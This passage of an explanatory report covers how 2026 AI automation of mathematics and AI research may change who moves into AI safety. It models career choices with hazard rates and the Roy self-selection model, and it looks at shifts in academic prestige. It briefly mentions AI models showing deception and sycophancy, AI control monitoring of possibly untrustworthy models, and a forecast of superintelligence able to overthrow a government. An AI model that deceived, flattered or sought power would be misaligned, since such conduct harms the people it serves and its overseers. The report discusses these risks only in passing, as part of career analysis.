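# How the automation of prestigious research changes who enters AI safety

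## AI safety as a field and the research that AI has begun to automate

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its best-known part is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Capability work makes the systems more powerful. Safety and capability work overlap in practice, because the same companies employ both kinds of researcher, and both spend their days writing code, training models and running experiments on them.

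During 2026, AI took over much of the coding and a growing share of the experiments at one leading company, and it solved mathematical problems of the kind that used to establish a researcher's career. Some mathematicians, programmers and researchers whose reputations rested on such work have turned to AI safety. It is harder to establish whether automation caused those moves and, if so, how many.

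### The work and the ways into it

Some technical safety researchers work on interpretability, which means looking inside a trained model to find out how it arrives at its output. Others write evaluations, or "evals", which test whether a model can do something dangerous or is inclined to. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be untrustworthy and design monitoring and restrictions that would work even if it is. A much smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Outside technical research, people draft regulation, advise governments and campaign. Others run the organisations, hand out grants or do field-building, which means bringing people into the field and training, placing and funding them.

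AI safety teams work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which works on control; government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office; and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

Some people enter AI safety through a degree, usually a doctorate under a supervisor who already works on the subject. Others are hired directly, which suits people who can already do the job. Many newcomers to research go through a fellowship, a funded programme of some weeks or months under a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the field's main fellowships, scheduled its autumn 2026 round for the ten weeks from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows get a mentor from a company or nonprofit, $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and their housing, meals and travel. Companies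 also run fellowships. OpenAI opened a pilot safety fellowship for outside researchers and engineers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

Most of the programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Admission can still be competitive. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, accepts around 3% of applicants. Its alumni have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits and Google DeepMind, and some later started doctorates at Oxford or Stanford, so one route into the field can lead to another. The directory also lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

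### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a measure in which two half-time workers make one) in 2025. Around 600 were in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was about 400 FTEs, of which 300 were technical.

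McAleese listed every organisation that seemed to belong to the field, 67 active technical ones and 49 others, and then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published work. McAleese described the number entered for each as "an intuitive guess". The guesses for the big companies look small, with 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, compared with 50 at the UK AI Security Institute.

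Most of the people the dataset leaves out do safety work without a safety label. It omits researchers who split the week between alignment and ordinary model evaluation, and academic groups that never describe themselves as working on AI safety. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's team alone had passed 40. Another noticed that each revision of the dataset had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total was 50 to 100% higher than the current one, which would make the technical side 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese answered that the new list was longer and that the model behind the historical figures had changed. That explains part of the pattern, but the current total may still be too low. Some entries are too high. The dataset counts 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although the centre also studies the ethics and history of AI.

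The jump from 400 to 1,100 therefore mixes real growth with a wider search, and doesn't show that the field nearly tripled in three years. McAleese's fitted growth rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But the model gives each organisation its 2025 headcount from its founding onwards, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the totals for early years, so technical staff probably grew faster than 21% a year.

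Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Extending McAleese's rates by a year gives roughly 1,400 people, but the underlying figures are themselves guesses. For recruitment, the order of magnitude matters most, because a few hundred mathematicians moving into AI safety would substantially enlarge the field while barely reducing the number of people in mathematics.

### What AI took on in 2026

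In the spring of 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* still described AI as a powerful assistant. Models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In February 2026 they solved more than half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen as a test. Nobody the magazine interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians.

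In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and guessed that this number grows only barely faster than the number of points. In July Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with the company's Claude Fable model, to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. This conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be run backwards, so no two starting points end up in the same place. The counterexample's determinant is −2 at every point, yet it sends three different points to the same place (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians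 grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, any one of that summer's results would have earned a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job. On 8 September, AI was used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The solution showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Howlett attributes it to mathematicians using an "opaque combination" of Anthropic and OpenAI models, but the credit remains in dispute.

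The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and Alpöge. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on Lean, had told Roytburg that models could not yet build a delicate proof of 150 pages. The Riemann proof made that judgement out of date about four months later. Buzzard also thought that machines were "abysmal" at posing good questions, and the results listed above don't refute that, because people had posed every one of the problems.

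Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

The best-known figure for AI research as a whole comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks. The caution is fair because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. The six-month rise is more informative than the level, provided that the raters applied the same standard throughout.

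As an outside check, the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, then sent researchers into Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

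### Tasks, occupations and expectations

AI automates a task, such as finding a counterexample or writing a function, when it does the task well enough that people stop doing it themselves. It automates an occupation when an employer no longer needs a person in the job. Students can expect automation years before either happens, and that expectation can change what they apply for.

Almost all the automation recorded in 2026 is of individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Anthropic's engineers now write little of their code, but they are still employed to direct and review what Claude writes. In the Jacobian case, Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem and later told Roytburg that a correct answer still left mathematicians wanting an explanation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects superintelligence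 by 2030 but argues that current models can't automate whole white-collar jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn.

Forecasters blur the distinction between automating work and ending an occupation. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that updates its forecasts about once a quarter, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a company might still keep its engineers and value them highly, as long as it values the AI more. The project's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, comes closer to describing the end of an occupation, because the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Even then, human researchers and AI working together might do better than AI alone.

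### How soon forecasters expect automated AI research

Forecasts of AI progress changed quickly during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On 10 November, in the seventh week of the MATS autumn fellowship, the project announced that all three expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029.

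Lifland and colleagues reached the new date using several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its ability to judge which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The project's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios that matched METR's findings.

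Most of these routes rely on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look, and the authors name the METR report as their biggest reason for the change. Their most aggressive model in August had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November. Either AI research accelerated to a degree that the model had rated very unlikely, or METR's central figure is too high, which its range is wide enough to allow. The authors also published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

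Other forecasts fall on both sides of 2030. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. Ajeya Cotra, who had recently been a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, told Wilbin earlier in 2026 that she expected the automation of AI research in the early 2030s, a forecast that predates the autumn's evidence. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has the latest forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

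Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because 2027 refers to the automation of AI research and 2040 to full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI research many times over with a fixed stock of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to give it high odds. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does all the research, progress will speed up and today's weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, will mostly disappear. Someone choosing a career who accepts Erdil's estimate still has to plan for a roughly one-in-five chance of upheaval within about two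 years.

### What automation might do to recruitment

The same news can draw a person into AI safety or keep them out. A doctoral student in number theory who reads about the Riemann hypothesis may conclude that the work that used to earn a post no longer will, and leave. The student may also conclude that systems this capable are dangerous, and go into AI safety to help. But safety research is largely AI research. If a company can do without its human AI researchers in 2027, the job may be gone by the time the student finishes a fellowship and then a doctorate, so the student may reasonably stay away.

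A count of researchers leaving universities for AI companies does not show how many are entering AI safety, because a job at an AI company may be safety work or capability work. Quanta Magazine reported that some mathematicians were moving to OpenAI, Google and start-ups that build AI for mathematics. One of them, Ernest Ryu of UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years, and a few months later took leave to join OpenAI's technical staff.

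Funding cuts in the United States also make it harder to tell why young mathematicians leave the subject. One who gave up on mathematics in 2026 may have done so because of Claude or because there was no funded place. Roytburg reported that federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72% under the Trump administration's cuts to the National Science Foundation, and that doctoral admissions at top research universities were down 15% in autumn 2026, the second year of decline. George Washington University planned to admit no funded doctoral students in mathematics.

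## How the prospect of automation enters a career decision

A doctoral student in number theory who is thinking of moving to AI safety has to decide how long to train and which field to work in afterwards. The sooner automation seems likely to come, the stronger the case against a long training in either field. But automation gives the student a reason to change fields only if it affects the two fields differently, or changes what the student thinks of them.

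### The cost of training time

Suppose that training takes T years and that the person's work is then worth v a year. The unit can be money, standing or good done for the world, as long as it stays the same throughout. At some unknown date AI takes over the work, and from then on a human's work of that kind is worth nothing. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year of this happening if it hasn't happened yet. If h never changes, the chance that the work still needs a human after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying v by that chance, and adding up over all the time after training ends, gives the expected value of the career:

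v · e^(−hT) / h

Here 1/h is the average time until automation, so v/h is the career's value to someone who needs no training. The factor e^(−hT) is the chance of finishing training before automation.

The median wait is 0.693/h. At h = 0.05 it is 13.9 years, which is close to Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation. At h = 0.35 it is 2 years. Jack Clark of Anthropic implied roughly this rate when he gave a 60% chance that AI research and development would be automated by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cited Clark's figure on its podcast in May 2026. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies an even higher rate.

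If automation has a constant annual hazard rate h of 0.05, a student starting a five-year doctorate has a 78% chance of finishing before automation, and someone starting a three-month fellowship has a 99% chance. At h = 0.35, the chances are 17% and 92%. Because the doctorate takes 4.75 years longer, it must multiply the value of each later year by e^(4.75h) to break even with the fellowship. This factor is 1.27 at the lower rate and 5.3 at the higher one.

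On this calculation, a doctorate is a good bet under Erdil's forecast, because it could easily make someone's research the required 27% more valuable. It is a bad bet under Clark's, which requires the research to become more than five times as valuable. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, part of its career guide, estimates that people's output increases by a factor of two to five as they advance along a career path, and a doctorate can account for only some of that increase.

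### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assigns no value to the years of training, but doctoral students produce research. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, argued from experience as an 80,000 Hours adviser that a doctorate is closer to an entry-level research job than to more school, though American programmes often start with a year or two of classes. If each doctoral year is worth half as much as a year of the fellow's later work, the break-even multiplier at the fast rate drops from 5.3 to 2.9. So a student whose thesis is useful safety research risks much less than one who wants the credential and writes about something else.

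Treating h as a deadline rather than a rate can change whether training seems worthwhile. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone with a five-year horizon who spends one year training and becomes 30% more productive for the other four. They would do 5.2 years' worth of work (1.3 × 4), slightly more than the 5 they would do without training. A five-year doctorate could never be worthwhile with a fixed five-year deadline, but if five years is only the average wait (h = 0.2), it is worthwhile once it makes later work 2.6 times as valuable. Lawsen warned about the same confusion in people who read a median forecast of 2027 as a prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, would arrive in 2027.

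Nobody knows h, and this uncertainty favours long training more than one might expect. Someone who gives even odds to h = 0.05 and h = 0.35 needs a multiplier of 1.39, not the roughly 3.3 that comes from averaging the multipliers for the two rates. The slow case has much more weight because the fellow can expect about 20 years of useful work if automation is slow and under 3 if it is fast. Even someone 90% sure of the fast rate would need a multiplier of only 2.2.

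Lawsen's calculation has this problem. It used a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which in early 2023 gave a 91% chance that AGI had not yet arrived and a 41% chance that it would still not have arrived six years later. Dividing 41 by 91, Lawsen concluded that a six-year delay keeps 45% of a career's value, so it must slightly more than double the person's impact to be worthwhile. But the same forecast gave an 11% chance of no AGI before 2050, which means that the hazard would fall by about half after 2029. If the hazard stayed at that lower rate, the delay would keep about 63% of the value, and a 1.6-fold improvement would be enough. Lawsen sensibly advised against taking the Metaculus figures at face value, but greater uncertainty would mostly lower the required improvement too.

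Students can't use a table of threatened occupations to find out how long a career will last. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six projections of how far AI can take over the tasks in each occupation, then built a seventh from records of how people use Claude and ChatGPT. The projections differed markedly. They also measure how much of a job AI could do or already does, not when an employer would stop wanting a person to do it.

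The case for long training weakens if a year's work is worth more when automation is close. Todd described the argument that people should act as if timelines are short, because short timelines are the most dangerous: AGI would arrive when the world was least prepared. If a year of safety work is worth ten times as much in the fast case as in the slow one, the break-even multiplier at even odds rises from 1.39 to 2.2.

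A reader of Lawsen's post made a related objection, arguing that early work counts for more because the field was growing fast and some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. The reader thought that if timelines were short, the field would still be growing at 10–20% a year when the danger came, and a year of community-building work would be worth about 10–20% more if done one year sooner. Lawsen replied that people working just before AGI will know much better what they are dealing with, and that experienced research leads may become more valuable as many more juniors join. Neither had measured the effect. A 14% annual decline in value, near the middle of the reader's range, would double the multiplier even at the slow rate.

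The next table gives the break-even multiplier for the five-year doctorate under several assumptions. The last row is based on a suggestion in the 80,000 Hours guide that the most consequential moments may come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties. Under that assumption, only being ready in time matters, and extra years of work in the slow case add nothing.

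| Assumption | Slow (h = 0.05) | Fast (h = 0.35) | Even odds of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 1.27 | 5.3 | 1.39 |
| Each doctoral year is worth half a year of the fellow's later work | 1.13 | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| A year's work loses about 14% of its value with each year that passes | 2.6 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| All the value comes at the moment of automation | 1.27 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The formula also assumes that v stays level until automation and then drops to zero, whereas Todd expects it to rise first. As AI takes over more of AI research, the part that still needs people becomes the bottleneck, and so becomes more valuable. Todd's example was software engineers who feel busier than before because their AI agents write more code than they can review. Africa (2026) made a similar case for alignment in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* AI is rapidly taking over technical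 execution, but researchers still have to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. In March 2026, Africa thought that AI was unlikely to replace this judgment within 18 months, and that the returns to senior researchers with good taste would rise sharply in the meantime.

If v rises by about 16% a year until automation, the multiplier at the fast rate falls from 5.3 to 2.6. This seems to favor the doctorate, since choosing and dropping one's own ideas is a good way to develop research taste, but a student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, long after the 18 months end in September 2027. Africa's argument therefore favors people who already have good judgment much more than people who plan to acquire it.

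### Why anyone would change fields

If AI threatens number theory and AI safety at the same rate and both need the same training, e^(−hT)/h is the same for both fields and cancels out of the comparison. Automation makes both careers worth less, but whichever had the higher v is still the better choice. For someone already trained in number theory, the shared threat is a weak reason to stay, because retraining takes time. At h = 0.35, three months of retraining reduces the value of the new career by about 8%.

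The expectation that AI will automate research may explain why a researcher moves into nursing. Because AI safety is also research, explaining a move there from another research field requires some further difference between the two fields.

The person's own field may be automated before safety research. If h is 0.35 in mathematics and 0.2 in safety, moving is the better choice even for someone who values a year of mathematics at 1.66 times a year of safety work. Mathematics looks unusually exposed because a computer can check a proof, but computers can also check results in parts of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods significantly reduced the failures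 while largely preserving the models' general ability.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science and which people are fairly good at evaluating, from conceptual research, which people can often evaluate only by thinking about it. Conceptual research is probably safer from automation for a while, though Carlsmith expects automated empirical researchers to help a great deal with automating it. A mathematician who leaves number theory to run experiments against a benchmark may therefore gain little time before that work is automated, and might gain more by moving into agent foundations.

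Safety work may also matter most before automation, which isn't true of most mathematics. If AI would prove a theorem in 2029 anyway, a mathematician who proves it in 2027 has brought it forward by two years. Safety research has to come before the systems it is meant to make safe. Shorter timelines reduce what a mathematician can add to mathematics, but may raise the value of each remaining year of safety work. This seems to be the best reason for a researcher who expects automation soon to move towards a field that AI is also automating, though it only applies to someone who can become useful quickly.

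Prestige can shift too, so that people admire solving a hard problem less than they did and working on AI safety more. A person's estimate of the danger from AI can also rise, which would be a reason to move even for someone with a guaranteed job in mathematics. News such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises both the fear of automation and the fear of AI, so the date of a move doesn't show which fear prompted it. It would help to know whether people moved at the same rate from fields that AI had barely touched.

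### Who leaves a threatened field

Economists usually approach this question through a 1951 paper by A. D. Roy on how people sort themselves into occupations. Roy imagined workers who could either hunt or fish. Each chooses whichever pays them more, so neither group is a random sample of the population. The teaching note *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* explains that the outcome depends on how skills are distributed and correlated. Heckman (2021), in *Generalized Roy Model*, writes a person's wage as the sum of their skills, each multiplied by its price in that occupation. When prices change, people move to where their skills earn the most, while the distribution of skill in the population stays the same.

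Suppose a strong mathematician's work is worth 10 and an average one's is worth 5. Their work in AI safety would be worth 8 and 3, so both stay in mathematics. AI then cuts the value of everyone's mathematics by 30%, to 7 and 3.5. Only the strong mathematician now moves to AI safety. But if their safety work would be worth 6 and 4 instead, only the average mathematician moves after the same cut.

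The difference comes from how much each field rewards ability. Roy's model usually measures ability in logarithms, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes, and assumes that it follows a bell curve. Let σₘ be the spread of ability in mathematics, σₛ the spread in safety and ρ the correlation between the two. If most mathematicians start out better off in mathematics, those who leave after a uniform cut are stronger mathematicians than average only when ρσₛ is greater than σₘ. Since ρ can't exceed 1, this requires that safety reward ability more unequally than mathematics does, and that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Otherwise the leavers are weaker mathematicians on average, though not necessarily weak safety researchers. If the two abilities are only weakly correlated, most of those who leave have an unusual talent for safety.

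Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the model's main implications hold even if skills aren't normally distributed, as long as the differences between people's skills have a log-concave distribution, which rules out very fat tails. Research talent may well have fat tails, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, so the prediction is less secure for the top of mathematics.

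AI is also unlikely to cut the value of all mathematical work by the same percentage. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), when automation removes only some of an occupation's tasks, the effect on wages depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people can do it, and wages rise. If it removes the most expert tasks, more people qualify for what is left, and wages tend to fall.

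Autor and Thompson (2025) found in *Expertise* that automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it eliminated inexpert tasks, and lowered wages and raised employment where it eliminated expert ones. For example, as computers took over inventory clerks' most expert tasks, the clerks' employment more than doubled and their real wages fell by 13%, according to an article from MIT Sloan.

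Finding a counterexample to a famous conjecture was among the most expert tasks in mathematics. If AI takes over such tasks and leaves people to check, explain and teach, the strongest mathematicians lose most of their advantage over average ones. In the earlier example, the value of the strong mathematician's work might fall from 10 to 5.5 and the average one's from 5 to 4.5. With safety work worth 6 and 4, the strong mathematician now leaves for safety work and the average one stays, the opposite of what happened under a uniform cut. But posing good problems may be the more expert task, as Kevin Buzzard's remarks in July suggested, in which case the best mathematicians would have more reason to stay. Predicting which group leaves with Roy's model therefore requires knowing which tasks AI has removed.

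Autor and Thompson point out that the same task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another, and coding may be an example within AI safety. Writing code often took senior researchers' time away from choosing experiments, while it was a barrier to entry for a number theorist who had never trained a model. AI that writes the code makes the senior researcher's judgment scarcer and more valuable. It also shortens the number theorist's retraining, which lowers T. Both effects make a quick move more attractive than a long course of study, but the new entrants will compete for supervision from the same few senior researchers.

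### The advice people get

Todd's 2026 advice is based on three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay it to the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop yielding improvements and progress stalls, perhaps for decades. Todd suggests aiming for the year when one's own impact would peak, since a person's ability to help rises with experience, while the leverage of the work falls as more people take AI seriously. Todd thinks most young people should therefore plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. Established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the near term.

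The hazard formula leads to a similar rule: more training is worthwhile as long as it raises your ability by a larger percentage each year than h plus the percentage of leverage the work loses. Todd guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A tenfold gain over ten years is a growth rate of 0.23 a year, and a hundredfold gain is 0.46. If h is 0.35, there is only a 3% chance of having the ten years, so waiting multiplies expected impact by 3 if the gain is hundredfold and by 0.3 if it is tenfold. At h = 0.05, either gain easily justifies the wait. Todd's general advice is sound, but for a graduate who takes the fast forecast seriously, the decision depends on the size of the gain, which Todd could only guess.

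Todd also says people can often move into AI safety within months. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed Todd, summarises the method as reading the essential material, taking an introductory course, asking people at likely employers what they need, applying widely, and producing a piece of work to show. The 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of Daniel Ziegler, who could already program. Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, how best to enter the field, studied deep reinforcement learning with a housemate for six weeks, and got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. At h = 0.35, a six-week delay reduces a career's value by 4%.

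But the examples in a career guide are naturally people for whom the plan worked. Todd acknowledged that many of the jobs are very competitive, and applicants can't choose how long the search takes. Someone who expects to spend a year on failed applications before winning a fellowship has a T of 1.25 years, which lowers the doctorate's break-even multiplier at the fast rate from 5.3 to 3.7.

The case for transferable skills is that AI may overtake whatever a person learns first. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Todd advised people to keep shifting to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. If AI overtakes each skill at a rate of h = 0.35 per year and another useful skill is always available, someone who can retrain in three months will spend 92% of the time doing useful work, while someone who needs five years each time will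 spend 36%. Learning quickly is therefore worth more than any single skill. The argument fails if AI learns everything at about the same time, because no useful skill would be left to learn.

Qureshi objected to Todd that AI safety research and engineering might be among the first jobs to be automated. Todd answered that people who leave too early miss the period when the remaining human work is most valuable, and that once AI can do nearly everything else, workers can move to jobs where customers want a human. This is good advice for maximising impact, and probably for maximising income over the next few years, but it is much riskier for someone who mainly wants steady employment until retirement.

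### Whether to start, or finish, a doctorate

In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a researcher who quit a German doctorate in technical AI safety advises most aspiring safety researchers to look for something else first. A doctorate takes three to seven years. The student is usually far from the companies that might use the research, has little computing power, and can wait months for feedback. Machine learning employers care more about good work than about degrees. The researcher notes that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees.

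The same essay gives some good reasons to do a doctorate. Students have the freedom to try their own ideas, which is how they learn to judge them. A student may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in AI safety, whereas a safety organisation would have filled the job with another safety researcher. Good doctoral programmes are often easier to get into than safety jobs, though the American funding cuts of 2026 have made that less true in mathematics. A reader replied that a doctorate is the easiest way for someone without one to get paid to do research, and that students can attend fellowships and training programmes along the way.

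These arguments are mostly about whether the doctoral years are useful in themselves, and at the fast rate that matters more than the credential. Lawsen pointed out that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to drop into one, so a student can start and reconsider when the evidence changes. But Lawsen also noted that it will be too late to switch if students only learn that timelines are short when AGI arrives.

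Finishing a degree is easier to justify than starting one because only the remaining years count. For a student with one year left, leaving for a three-month fellowship saves only nine months. At h = 0.35, the degree then has to make later work 1.3 times as valuable to be worth finishing. The figure is 1.8 with two years left and 5.3 for someone who hasn't started. A student near the end should usually finish, even on fast timelines, if they want to become a professor or work in policy, where the title gives some credibility. A first-year student with a topic unrelated to AI and an offer of a safety job should probably take the job.

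Useful human work may not end all at once, though the discussion so far assumes it will. In the LessWrong post *When do alignment researchers retire?*, Taylor (2024) asked when people would stop being useful to alignment research and suggested that the answer might differ by role. People might supply information about human values, test systems for signs of misalignment, set the research agenda, or make up for technical weaknesses in the AI.

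Seth Herd answered that some people would probably go on doing technical alignment research for a few years between AGI and superintelligence. Herd expected their work to matter most while AI was better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others. Ryan Greenblatt thought working out what should happen with the future could occupy people for tens or hundreds of years. If they are right, h is high for running experiments and much lower for deciding what the experiments are for. Someone choosing a career now would do well to quickly learn how to run experiments, and to use that work to reach a position where they can decide what experiments are for.

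## Prestige and its effect on recruitment

Prestige is the standing that peers and the public grant for work they see as difficult and valuable. It helps decide who gets jobs, students and prizes, and for many pure mathematicians it is a large part of the reward. In the hazard formula, v can represent prestige as well as money or the good the work does. AI can make a field less attractive without eliminating any jobs, by making the admired work easy to produce.

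### How mathematicians earn credit

Mathematicians give the most credit to whoever first publishes a proof that others wanted and couldn't find. Earlier mathematicians often kept their methods secret. Tartaglia told Cardano how to solve cubic equations only after Cardano swore not to reveal the method, and Newton sent Leibniz his method of calculus as an anagram. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) argues that the academies and journals of the Enlightenment ended this secrecy by giving priority to whoever printed first. A publication then announced the result, identified the people behind it and showed that they understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions, because producing a deep theorem required understanding it.

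Some kinds of work bring much less prestige. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia and founded a machine-learning start-up, writes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions count for nothing, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. His own career followed these rules. The hard part of one of his preprints was finding definitions that made a new theorem easy to state and prove. He never submitted it to a journal, but he later used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem. That solution permanently raised his status, although he considers the definitions the better mathematics.

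Bessis also announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that some young mathematician would write out the proof, but later realised that the announcement had removed the incentive because the credit was already taken. Something similar can happen to a whole subfield. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts how William Thurston, early in his career, quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the area.

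### When theorems become cheap

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to push mathematicians away from what they call an "ownership culture", in which the profession centres on priority and publication records (*Mathematics of the Future*, 2026). Language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help, so a hiring committee can't infer much about a candidate from a good paper. Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, where people can show their understanding of the subject.

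The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* describes a research result that took little human effort. In July, Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough". He prodded the model each time it failed, and it eventually refuted a hypothesis about network flows. Rybin said he checked the counterexample and posted it online while watching a film with friends.

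Some of the lost prestige may move to other work within mathematics. In the summer an OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate. The construction filled a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance result, told the newspaper that the best models overexplain the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones. Good exposition is therefore scarcer relative to theorems than it was when mathematicians looked down on it.

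Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends, among other things, changing academic incentives because the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work are changing so fast. The recommendations came from 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard in October. If departments soon start rewarding the work of explaining mathematics, young mathematicians who are good at it will have a new reason to stay in the field.

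A mathematician who no longer sees much point in publishing theorems may also go to work on mathematics at an AI company. In 2025, Ken Ono, who held an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, wondered whether writing 20 more papers for specialists would serve science better than taking part in the AI movement, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Ono then took leave and became the founding mathematician of Axiom Math, a start-up that develops AI tools to verify proofs. The falling value of papers gave Ono a reason to leave the university, but no particular reason to choose AI safety.

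### Jacob Tsimerman's move to AI safety

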